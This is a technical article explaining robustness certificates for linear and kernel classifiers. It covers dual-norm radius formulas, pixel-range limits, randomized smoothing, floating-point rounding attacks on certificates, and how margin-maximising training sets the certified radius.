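# Provable robustness certificates for linear and kernel classifiers

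## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained classifier puts every input within a stated distance of a given input into the same class. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. People began to want such proofs because classifiers turned out to be easy to fool. Spammers altered their messages until filters let them through, and researchers later found that changes too small to see could make an accurate image classifier give wrong answers with high confidence. Researchers proposed defences, but new attacks broke many of them. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a size below which no change to a given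 input can alter the decision, both for kernel classifiers (defined below) and for small neural networks.

### Scores and score margins

A training set is a fixed list of example inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with its correct class, or label. Every input is a list of numbers. For example, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) uses greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A training algorithm searches a family of functions for one that fits the examples well. This function is the classifier, and it doesn't change after training.

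A classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes one score f(x), whose sign gives the decision. With more classes, it usually computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. The score margin is |f(x)| in the two-class case and the highest score minus the second highest when there is one score per class. For example, if a picture of a 4 scores 2.1 for class 4, 1.4 for class 9 and less for every other class, its score margin is 0.7.

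The robustness of a decision depends on the size of the margin relative to how fast the scores change as the input changes. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 7, but it also makes the scores change ten times as fast and leaves every decision the same. Much of the work of certification is bounding that rate of change.

The simplest family is the linear classifier, with score

f(x) = w·x + b

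where w·x means: multiply each number in the input by its own weight and add up the results. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when inputs have two numbers, a plane when they have three, and a "hyperplane" beyond that. A multiclass linear classifier has one weight vector and one offset for each class.

### Kernel classifiers

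Flat boundaries do not separate every pair of classes. A kernel classifier can draw curved ones, because its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x) + b

The kernel k measures the similarity, and training sets the coefficients α. (Some versions leave out b.) Four kernels matter here, with ‖x − z‖ standing for the ordinary straight-line distance between two inputs:

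- linear: k(x, z) = x·z
- polynomial: k(x, z) = (x·z + c)^d, where d is often 2, 3 or 9
- Gaussian: k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)
- Laplacian: k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/σ)

With the linear kernel, the sum reduces to a single weight vector, so the classifier is linear. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels equal 1 when the two inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as they move apart. Setting γ = 1/(2σ²) gives both the same length scale σ. At distance σ, the Gaussian kernel is 0.61 and the Laplacian is 0.37, but at 3σ the Gaussian is smaller, at 0.011 compared with 0.050. The Gaussian kernel has a rounded peak, while the Laplacian has a sharp point at each training input, which complicates any certificate that relies on slopes.

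Each of these kernels is also an inner product, the same multiply-and-add operation as w·x, in another space called the feature space. For example, the polynomial kernel with c = 0 and d = 2 on inputs (u, v) equals the inner product of the inputs after each is mapped to (u², √2·uv, v²). The equation of the circle u² + v² = 1 is linear in these new coordinates, so a linear classifier there can separate points inside the circle from points outside it. The Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but nobody computes coordinates in it because training needs only inner products, which the kernel supplies.

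In feature space, a kernel classifier has a weight vector like any linear one. The length of that vector is called the RKHS norm, after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the set of functions a kernel generates. We can compute it from the kernel and the coefficients alone, since ‖f‖² is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of training inputs.

### What training minimises

Three kernel classifiers recur in this field: the support vector machine (SVM), kernel logistic regression and kernel ridge regression. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares all three. In their standard form, each minimises the sum of a loss that penalises poor fit to the training labels and a penalty λ‖f‖² that keeps the RKHS norm small. They differ in how the loss depends on the product y·f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1 and the product is positive when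 the decision is right.

| Method | Loss on one example | y·f(x) = −1 | y·f(x) = 0.5 | y·f(x) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kernel logistic regression | log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) | 1.31 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Kernel ridge regression | (y − f(x))² | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

Ridge regression, in the last row, pulls every score towards +1 or −1, so when the label is +1 it penalises a correct score of 3 as heavily as a wrong score of −1. But training it only requires solving one system of linear equations. The logistic regression loss keeps falling as the score moves further onto the correct side, though by less and less. The SVM's hinge loss is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1.

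All three end up as weighted sums of similarities because of the representer theorem, which the survey *Kernel methods in machine learning* explains. The theorem shows that even when training searches an infinite-dimensional space of functions, the best one is always a combination of kernels centred on the training inputs. In an SVM, most of the coefficients are usually zero. The training inputs with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors, and there can still be tens of thousands of them.

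In writing on SVMs, "margin" means the distance from the boundary to the closest training inputs, which the training algorithm makes as large as it can. That distance is a property of the training set, whereas the score margin is a property of the input being tested. Many multiclass SVMs also have no single score per class. For example, Ranzato and Zanella train one two-class SVM for every pair of classes, or 45 for ten digits, and their classifier outputs the class that the most SVMs choose.

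### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ changes the input from x to x + δ. Bounding its size requires a choice of norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbed inputs up to a given size form a ball around x, but only the L2 ball is round. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in their survey *SoK* that when the input has two numbers, the L1 ball is a diamond and the L-infinity ball is a square.

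A certified radius is meaningful only with its norm, because the norm determines which changes to an image the ball contains. An L-infinity ball lets every pixel change slightly at once, like faint noise over the whole picture. An L1 ball lets the adversary concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, or on one. L2 falls between them, and Hein and Andriushchenko describe the typical L2 perturbation as spread out but still localised. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all three. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 therefore contains every possible image, while an L1 ball of radius 1 allows no more total change than flipping one pixel.

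A legal image must also have pixel values between 0 and 1. A proof that ignores this limit is still valid because it covers all the legal images in the ball, but it may give a smaller radius than necessary because it also covers many impossible ones.

### Three distances

The robust radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For most nonlinear classifiers, finding it exactly means solving a hard optimisation problem, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds on it.

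From below comes the certified radius, a distance within which someone has proved that the decision cannot change. From above comes the attack distance. An attack is a search procedure that looks for a decision-changing perturbation, usually by following the slope of the scores, and the attack distance is the size of the smallest one it has found. Yadav and colleagues estimate it by bisection, running an attack at one size and then trying a smaller size after a success or a larger one after a failure. Papers on neural networks often use other names, *CNN-Cert* (2018) among them: "minimum adversarial distortion" for the robust radius and "certified lower bound" for the certified radius. Under any names, the order is

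certified radius ≤ robust radius ≤ attack distance.

A successful attack finds an input that the classifier labels differently from the original, so the nearest such input is at most that far away. A valid proof rules out any such input within the certified radius. If an attack succeeds within that radius, the proof or the arithmetic that implements it contains a mistake.

Suppose the certified radius is 1.2 and the attack distance is 2.0. No perturbation of size 1.2 or less changes the decision, and at least one of size 2.0 does. It is unknown whether any perturbation between those sizes changes it. A better proof might narrow this range by raising the certified radius, or a better attack might narrow it by lowering the attack distance.

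The same bracketing works for a whole test set, a collection of labelled inputs kept out of training. Certified accuracy at a given perturbation size is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, shows to be robust at that size. Accuracy under attack is the share still classified correctly after a given attack limited to the same size. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, the verifier proves 800 of those robust and an attack causes errors on 80 others, then the share that is both correctly classified and robust lies between 80% and 87%, with 70 images undecided.

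### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every input it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it proves robustness for every robust input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always reports a radius of zero is sound. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) calls such a bound trivial. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) applies both ideas to radii. A radius is sound if no perturbation up to that size changes the decision, and complete if every larger radius includes a perturbation that does. The radius with both properties is the robust radius. Some certificates, mostly for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

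Neither a failed attack nor a failed proof by an incomplete verifier settles whether an input is robust. An attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, and Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) remark in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that another technique might still succeed. An incomplete verifier may fail on a robust input because its bounds are too loose. Ranzato and Zanella illustrate this with a toy polynomial-kernel SVM that assigns the same class to every point of a certain square. They bounded its score over the square with two sound methods. The cruder one returned the range −9.2 to 12.7, which includes both signs and so proves nothing. The more careful one returned 0.2 to 3.1, which is all positive and so proves the decision stable.

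### Stability, correctness and the training data

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but not that it is correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for a standard certification method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method proved the decision stable for 70.1% of images, but its certified accuracy, the share of images with decisions both provably stable and correct, was 56.1%. The decision was therefore provably stable but wrong for about one image in seven.

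Definitions differ on whether robustness requires a correct prediction. Li and colleagues define robustness relative to the true label, so a misclassified input counts as non-robust. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) instead measures robustness radii for both correctly classified and misclassified inputs. The second convention is cleaner for linear and kernel classifiers because the robust radius measures only how far an input can be perturbed without changing the classifier's decision, and correctness enters only through certified accuracy. A larger radius is not always better, since changing enough pixels can turn a 4 into a real 9, and a classifier that still answers 4 is then wrong.

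If an adversary can tamper with the training data, a different guarantee is needed, about how many training examples must change before a decision changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classes this attack as poisoning. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where changing two of thousands of training labels could make a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

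### Why study such simple models

Linear and kernel classifiers are still in use. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST, state that predictive systems still dominate industrial applications of AI, and they include SVMs and logistic regression among their standard examples. Ranzato and Zanella list malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering among the uses of SVMs, all of which involve a real adversary. Yadav and colleagues regard kernel classifiers as a good lightweight alternative to neural networks on less complex datasets.

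Guarantees for linear classifiers are also easy to compute. The robust radius in L2 is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and a similar formula that measures the weights with the dual norm gives the radius in L1 and L-infinity. Complete verification is NP-complete for the common type of neural network built from piecewise linear units, so no known method stays fast as the network grows.

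Kernel classifiers fall between these two cases. The score is still linear in feature space, but the adversary changes the input, and a nonlinear kernel makes the decision boundary curved in input space, which makes certification difficult. Yadav and colleagues wanted a certificate for the classifiers they tested, but used attack distances instead because of this curved boundary.

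## The exact certificate for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, changing the input x by δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, regardless of x. To change the decision, an adversary must push the score past zero, so w·δ must cancel f(x). A certificate therefore needs only an upper bound on |w·δ| for perturbations of a given size.

Hölder's inequality supplies one: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* × ‖δ‖. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the largest change in score that a perturbation of size one can cause. A short argument for each norm shows which dual norm goes with it:

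- L-infinity: if no input number changes by more than ε, each term wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|, so the sum is at most ε times the L1 norm of w.
- L1: each term is at most |δᵢ| times the largest weight, so the sum is at most the total change times the L-infinity norm of w.
- L2: w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1.

If ‖δ‖ is smaller than |f(x)|/‖w‖*, the score can't reach zero and the decision stands. This makes |f(x)|/‖w‖* a certified radius.

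To show that it is also the robust radius, we need a perturbation of that size that brings the score to zero. Suppose the score is positive (for a negative score, reverse every sign below). In L-infinity, the adversary lowers every input number that has a positive weight by ε and raises every one that has a negative weight by ε. In L2, the adversary moves the input a distance ε in the direction of −w, straight at the boundary. In L1, the whole change goes into the single input number with the largest weight. Each of these lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖*, the most that Hölder's inequality permits, so the score reaches zero at ε = |f(x)|/‖w‖* and any larger step changes the decision. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the attack and the radius from this same duality. For a two-class linear classifier we therefore have

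robust radius = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

and the certified radius, the robust radius and the distance found by the best attack are all the same number.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Robust radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 (L-infinity) | 3 | (3, −1) |
| L2 | 5 (L2) | 2.4 | (1.56, 0.08) |
| L-infinity | 7 (L1) | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (1.29, 0.29) |

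All three points lie on the line 3u + 4v = 5. The L1 attack changes only the second number, because its weight is larger. The L-infinity attack lowers both by the same amount, and the L2 attack lowers them in the ratio 3 to 4. The dual norm is the same for every input, so a verifier computes it once and then needs only one score and one division per input.

### The effect of dimension

Suppose a linear classifier of 28 × 28 images has 784 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and gives an image a score of 2. The L2 norm of the weights is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the L2 radius is about 0.71. The L1 norm of the weights is 78.4, so the L-infinity radius is only about 0.026, or between six and seven of the 255 steps from black to white. The L1 radius is 20.

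These three numbers measure the same perturbation. If every pixel moves by 0.0255 against the sign of its weight, the largest change is 0.0255, the straight-line length is 0.0255 × 28 = 0.71, and the total change is 20. An L-infinity radius that is lower than the L2 radius therefore does not mean that the classifier is weaker in one norm than in the other.

The L-infinity radius, however, depends on how the weights are spread. Suppose a second classifier has a single weight of 2.8 and 783 zeros, and the same score of 2. Its L2 radius is still 0.71, but its L-infinity radius is also 0.71, which is 28 times the first classifier's. In general, the L1 norm of d weights is at least their L2 norm and at most √d times that norm, and it reaches the maximum when all the weights have equal size.

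*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. If the weights have average magnitude m and the input has n numbers, shifting every number by ε in the direction opposite to its weight's sign lowers the score by εmn. This effect grows with n even though ε doesn't. The paper concludes that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

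They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered test images, but 99% after an attack that shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They called the attack the fast gradient sign method because it uses only the sign of each slope. It is an approximation for neural networks, but for two-class logistic regression it is the optimal L-infinity attack constructed above. If pixel values may leave the range 0 to 1, the model's certified accuracy at 0.25 is therefore also 1%, and no other attack or proof could change that figure.

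The result is historically important, but it doesn't hold for every linear classifier of 3s and 7s. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) repeated the experiment with a penalty on large weights, starting the weights at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The same attack at the same size then caused 59% error, while error on unaltered images rose to 4%. A shift of 0.25 is also easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this size was acceptable because the images are almost entirely black or white, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

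Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score w·x and the perturbation's effect on it both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had 2.7% error. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was therefore almost the same, 0.16 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, although the large images have 51 times as many dimensions.

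They also constructed a high-dimensional problem on which a linear classifier is highly robust. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. If the weights were exactly zero on the left and equal on the right, with the boundary midway between the classes, the formula would give an L-infinity radius of 0.5. An adversary would have to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person couldn't name the class of that image either.

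A large number of dimensions lets a classifier be accurate while relying on very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the radius small on its own. In an example adapted from Zhao, each of n features equals +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the class, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds the features has an average score of 0.1n on the correct side, with a standard deviation of √n. It is right 84% of the time with 100 features and 99.7% of the time with 784. The L1 norm of its weights is n, so the average score corresponds to an L-infinity distance of 0.1n/n = 0.1 from the boundary in both cases. The extra features raise the accuracy, but the distance stays at a tenth of the noise in any single feature. Goodfellow and colleagues are therefore right that many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer in problems like this one, and so are Tanay and Griffin that enlarging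 an image, which adds pixels but no new weak evidence, doesn't make a classifier more vulnerable.

### Several classes

A multiclass linear classifier has a score f_j(x) = w_j·x + b_j for each class j. Let c be the winning class. The difference between its score and a rival's,

f_c(x) − f_j(x) = (w_c − w_j)·x + b_c − b_j,

is again a linear score, and rival j overtakes when it falls below zero. The two-class formula gives the distance at which that happens, and the robust radius is the smallest such distance over all the rivals:

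robust radius = minimum over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖*

The runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the earlier picture of a 4, with scores of 2.1 for class 4 and 1.4 for class 9, also has a score of 0.9 for class 7. If the weight difference between 4 and 9 has dual norm 0.5, the nearest point where their scores tie is at distance 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If the weight difference between 4 and 7 has dual norm 2, the nearest tie is at distance 1.2/2 = 0.6. The robust radius is therefore at most 0.6, and a verifier that checked only the runner-up would be unsound.

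The formula stays exact even if some other class is already ahead of both 7 and 4 at the nearest point where they tie. That class's score must have passed the score of class 4 on the way there, so its distance is smaller and class 7's distance is not the minimum. Hein and Andriushchenko obtain the formula, without the offsets, as a special case of their general bound, which gives only a lower limit for most nonlinear classifiers.

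The exact certificate divides the score margin by ‖w_c − w_j‖*. Bounding each class's score separately would instead divide it by ‖w_c‖* + ‖w_j‖*, which is sound but can be far too conservative. This is because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no decision but can make the separate norms arbitrarily large. For example, with a one-dimensional input and weights of 100 and 99, the norm of the difference is 1 and the sum of the norms is 199, so the separate bound would certify a radius 199 times smaller than the exact one.

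The sign attack also loses its guarantee of being optimal here. The best L-infinity attack picks one rival and follows the signs of w_c − w_j, whereas the slope of the training loss blends all the rivals together. It can still do a great deal of damage. Against a linear classifier of all ten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reached 99.9% error with a shift of 0.25. (Multiclass SVMs in which two-class machines vote need a different calculation, since an adversary may have to flip several of them at once.)

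### Inputs confined to a range

When pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the nearest boundary point may not be a legal image, so the formula may underestimate the distance to the nearest legal image that changes the decision. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms that compute this distance for all three norms.

To lower a positive two-class score, a pixel with a positive weight can decrease by at most its own value, and a pixel with a negative weight can increase by at most one minus its value. With these limits, the procedure differs for each of the three norms.

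In L-infinity, every pixel moves by t, or to its limit if it has less room than that. The score falls by the sum of |wᵢ| × min(t, roomᵢ), and the robust radius is the t at which this sum equals f(x). The sum is piecewise linear in t, with a bend wherever a pixel runs out of room, so the algorithm sorts the pixels by room and checks the segments in order until it finds the one where the sum reaches f(x). In L1, the algorithm sorts the pixels by |wᵢ| and pushes them to their limits one at a time, starting with the largest weight and moving the last pixel only as far as necessary. In L2, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight until it hits its limit, and the algorithm increases the common factor until the score reaches zero.

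Sorting is the slowest step, so the calculation takes O(d log d) time for d pixels, only slightly more than reading the image takes. For several classes, one repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest answer. If the score is still positive when every pixel has reached its limit, no legal image changes the decision.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the two-pixel input x = (0.9, 0.2) has a score of 1.5. Ignoring the pixel limits, the radii are 0.375 in L1, 0.3 in L2 and 0.214 in L-infinity, but all three attacks would push the second pixel below zero. With the limits in place, the second pixel stops at 0 and the first must fall to 0.667 to bring the score to 0. This increases the radii to 0.433, 0.307 and 0.233.

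According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the main attacks of the time handled the limits by computing an unrestricted perturbation and then clipping any out-of-range pixel back into range. Clipping can make an attack fail. In the example, the unrestricted L2 attack reaches (0.72, −0.04). Clipping moves this to (0.72, 0), where the score is still 0.16 and the decision hasn't changed. An attack distance computed this way no longer matches the exact certificate, even for a linear classifier.

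The effect could be substantial on handwritten digits, because a black pixel can only get lighter and a white one only darker. The earlier classifier has 784 weights of size 0.1. If every pixel is fully black or fully white and half of them can move only in the direction that raises the score, only the other half can lower it, so the L-infinity radius doubles from 0.026 to 0.051.

### Random noise and the same radius

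Randomized smoothing provides certificates for classifiers that have no convenient formula. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any base classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the class that the base classifier most often assigns to copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. With two classes, if the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the winning class has probability p, the smoothed classifier's decision can't change within an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left.

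A linear classifier is a good test of this method because we already know the exact radius. The score of a noisy copy is f(x) plus normal noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. That noise is symmetric, so more than half of the copies keep the sign of f(x), and the smoothed classifier makes the same decision as the original. The winning class has probability p = Φ(|f(x)| / (σ‖w‖₂)). Substituting p into the radius formula cancels Φ and σ, leaving the exact radius, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Cohen and colleagues prove both that the decisions match and that the radius is exact.

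In the first worked example, with score 12 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, noise with σ = 1 gives p = Φ(2.4) = 0.992 and a radius of 2.4. Doubling σ to 2 lowers p to Φ(1.2) = 0.885, but the radius is still 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

This match follows from how Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem. Among all base classifiers with the same p, they find the one whose smoothed decision a given perturbation could most easily change, which is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The theorem therefore gives every base classifier with that p the linear classifier's radius. This radius can be very loose for other base classifiers, and they construct one whose smoothed version never changes its decision anywhere but still receives a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

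Smoothing does not increase the certified radius for a two-class linear classifier, and in practice it reduces it a little. Because p is usually unknown, the method classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower bound on p. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies, even if they all agree. With 100 copies, their formula gives at most 1.5σ. In the example with σ = 1, where the true radius is 2.4, 100 copies would certify at most 1.5 and 100,000 would typically certify about 2.36.

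The equivalence also requires that there be only two classes. A multiclass linear classifier can assign a narrow strip of inputs to one class. If the strip is much narrower than the noise, most noisy copies of an input inside it land outside, so smoothing can change the decision.

### Rounding errors

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic. A computer stores a number to a fixed precision, about 16 significant digits in the common 64-bit format, and rounds after each operation. A computed radius can therefore be slightly larger than the true one, and the supposedly certified region then contains inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class.

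Jin and colleagues showed that an attacker can find such inputs. Their attack on a linear classifier moves the input along w by the computed radius, which puts it almost exactly on the boundary. It then tries thousands of nearby perturbations, changing individual numbers by one or two of the smallest steps the format can represent, and checks whether any changes the decision without exceeding the computed radius.

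A perturbation's length is also computed and subject to rounding, so the researchers counted successful attacks under two rules. Under the weaker rule, the length computed by ordinary software had to be within the computed radius. Under the stronger rule, a guaranteed upper limit on the true length had to be within it. They tested 10,000 randomly generated linear classifiers at each input size up to 100 numbers. As the inputs got longer, the success rate levelled off at around 50% under the weaker rule and around 5% under the stronger one. An exact certificate should allow no successes. The researchers checked that the 50% rate arises because rounding is about as likely to raise the radius as to lower it, and the attack can work only when the radius is raised.

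They then trained 45 linear SVMs on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, one for each pair of digits. Under the weaker rule, the attack succeeded on some images for 44 of the 45 SVMs. Its highest success rate was 23.24% of the images, against the SVM for 1s and 5s. Under the stronger rule, it succeeded for 11 of the 45, on at most 0.16% of the images.

The violations are tiny. In one example, on a scale where white is 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation that changed the decision measured 333.6087764918924. A gap this small doesn't affect a rough estimate of robustness, but it matters when another system relies on the certificate as a proof, because an adversary can produce counterexamples on demand.

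No single safety allowance can be subtracted from every radius to correct the error for all classifiers, because the error depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers involved. In an artificial example with weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, and with inputs and an offset of 3.3 × 10⁹, Jin and colleagues got errors in the radius of around 1,000.

Interval arithmetic does fix the problem. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of the radius, so the true radius can't be smaller than the reported one. When Jin and colleagues did this for the random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to 0% at every input size under both rules. The certificate is then sound on a real machine, though slightly below the exact value.

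### A linear layer on fixed features

Many classifiers are linear only in their last step. A fixed feature extractor turns the image x into a feature vector z, and a linear layer computes the score u·z + b. Dividing the absolute score by the dual norm of u gives an exact radius in feature space, but the adversary changes the image. If the extractor only multiplies every pixel by ten, a radius of 2 in feature space is a radius of 0.2 in the image.

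The conversion is exact when the extractor is a linear map z = Wx, where the matrix W has one row per feature. The score is then u·(Wx) + b = (Wᵀu)·x + b, which is a linear classifier of the image with weights Wᵀu. Its robust radius is the absolute score divided by ‖Wᵀu‖*. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) states this result for L2 and L-infinity perturbations, with two or more classes.

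A nonlinear extractor, such as most of a neural network, also requires a limit L on how far the features can move, in L2, per unit of change in the image. The decision then holds within a radius of |u·z + b| / (L‖u‖₂). This radius is usually much smaller than the exact one, because the image change that moves the features furthest may not move them toward the decision boundary, and the extractor may be most sensitive only on very different images. Without L, the distance in feature space gives no certified radius for the image. Steunou and colleagues use the same multiplication for the reverse arrangement, a linear extractor followed by a nonlinear network.

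They study which linear extractor to choose. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each image by its position along the directions in which the training images vary most, and each direction usually involves most of the pixels. Sparse PCA restricts each direction to a few pixels, and in their MNIST experiments it kept about 5% of the weights. They argue that sparsity shrinks ‖Wᵀu‖* and so enlarges the certified radius in both norms.

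The argument that sparse PCA gives a larger certified radius than ordinary PCA is plausible for L-infinity but fails for L2. Every row of W has length one in both methods. A row spread evenly over 784 pixels has an L1 norm of 28, while a row spread evenly over 39 pixels has an L1 norm of about 6.2, so a classifier that used only the sparser feature would have 4.5 times the L-infinity radius for the same score. For L2, the rows of W in ordinary PCA are also perpendicular, which makes ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equal to ‖u‖₂. Sparse PCA does not require perpendicular rows, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ can be smaller or larger than ‖u‖₂, and its worst case is never better than PCA's.

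The experiments don't settle the question, because Steunou and colleagues put a small nonlinear network on top of the features and measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. On MNIST, under a sign attack that shifted each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA and stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also did better against L2 attacks, though on MNIST only for larger perturbations. The exact formula gives no reason to expect an advantage against L2 attacks, so it must come from larger score margins, from the nonlinear network, or from attacks that happened to be less effective on the sparse PCA model.

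## How training determines the margin

The robust radius of an input to a linear classifier is the absolute value of its score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Training determines the weights, so different training methods can classify the same examples perfectly and still leave them at very different distances from the boundary.

### The largest radius for every training point

Training data are linearly separable if some hyperplane puts every training input on its correct side. Usually many hyperplanes do, and each guarantees the training set a different radius. With labels y of +1 and −1, the smallest radius over the training points is

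minimum over i of yᵢf(xᵢ) / ‖w‖*.

The largest radius that one hyperplane can guarantee for every training point is D/2, where D is the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, measured in the perturbation norm. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

No hyperplane can give every training point a radius greater than D/2. Suppose every radius is at least r. The score is then at least r‖w‖* at every positive point and at most −r‖w‖* at every negative one. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so each bound holds throughout the hull of its class. Let p and q be the closest points of the two hulls. Their scores differ by at least 2r‖w‖*, and by at most D‖w‖* by Hölder's inequality, since p and q are D apart. Therefore r ≤ D/2.

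Some hyperplane achieves D/2. The differences p − q between a point p of the positive hull and a point q of the negative hull form a convex set. None of them is shorter than D, so the set lies outside the ball of radius D around zero. A hyperplane always separates two convex sets that don't overlap. Its weights w satisfy w·(p − q) ≥ w·δ for every δ in the ball, and the largest value of w·δ there is D‖w‖*. Every positive training point therefore scores at least D‖w‖* more than every negative one. Choosing b so that zero is midway between the lowest score of a positive point and the highest score of a negative point gives every training point a radius of at least D/2.

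Training can find the best hyperplane without computing the hulls. Rescaling w and b doesn't change any decision, so we can fix the scale by requiring yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point, with equality for the closest. The guaranteed radius is then 1/‖w‖*, and the best hyperplane is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) proves this equivalence for any norm, following earlier work on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and colleagues. For L2 perturbations, the best hyperplane is the one a linear SVM finds when it tolerates no training errors.

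For example, suppose the training set has one positive point at (2, 1) and one negative point at (−2, −1). Each hull is a single point, and the difference between them is (4, 2), which has an L1 norm of 6, an L2 norm of about 4.47 and an L-infinity norm of 4. The best guarantee in each norm is half that value. Each requires different weights, but b is 0 in all three cases.

| Weights | Best against | L1 radius | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
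|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | L1 | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | L2 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (1, 0) | L-infinity | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Training for L2 here gives an L-infinity radius a sixth smaller than the largest achievable. With more features, the reduction can be much larger. Suppose the two training points are v and −v, where v has one entry of 1 and 783 entries of 0.05. The L2-optimal weights are v, which give an L2 radius of 1.72 but an L-infinity radius of only 0.074, because the 783 small weights make the L1 norm large. Weights that are zero except on the first entry give a radius of 1 in both norms. The norm used in training should therefore match the perturbations that will occur in use.

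### Regularisation as a shared budget

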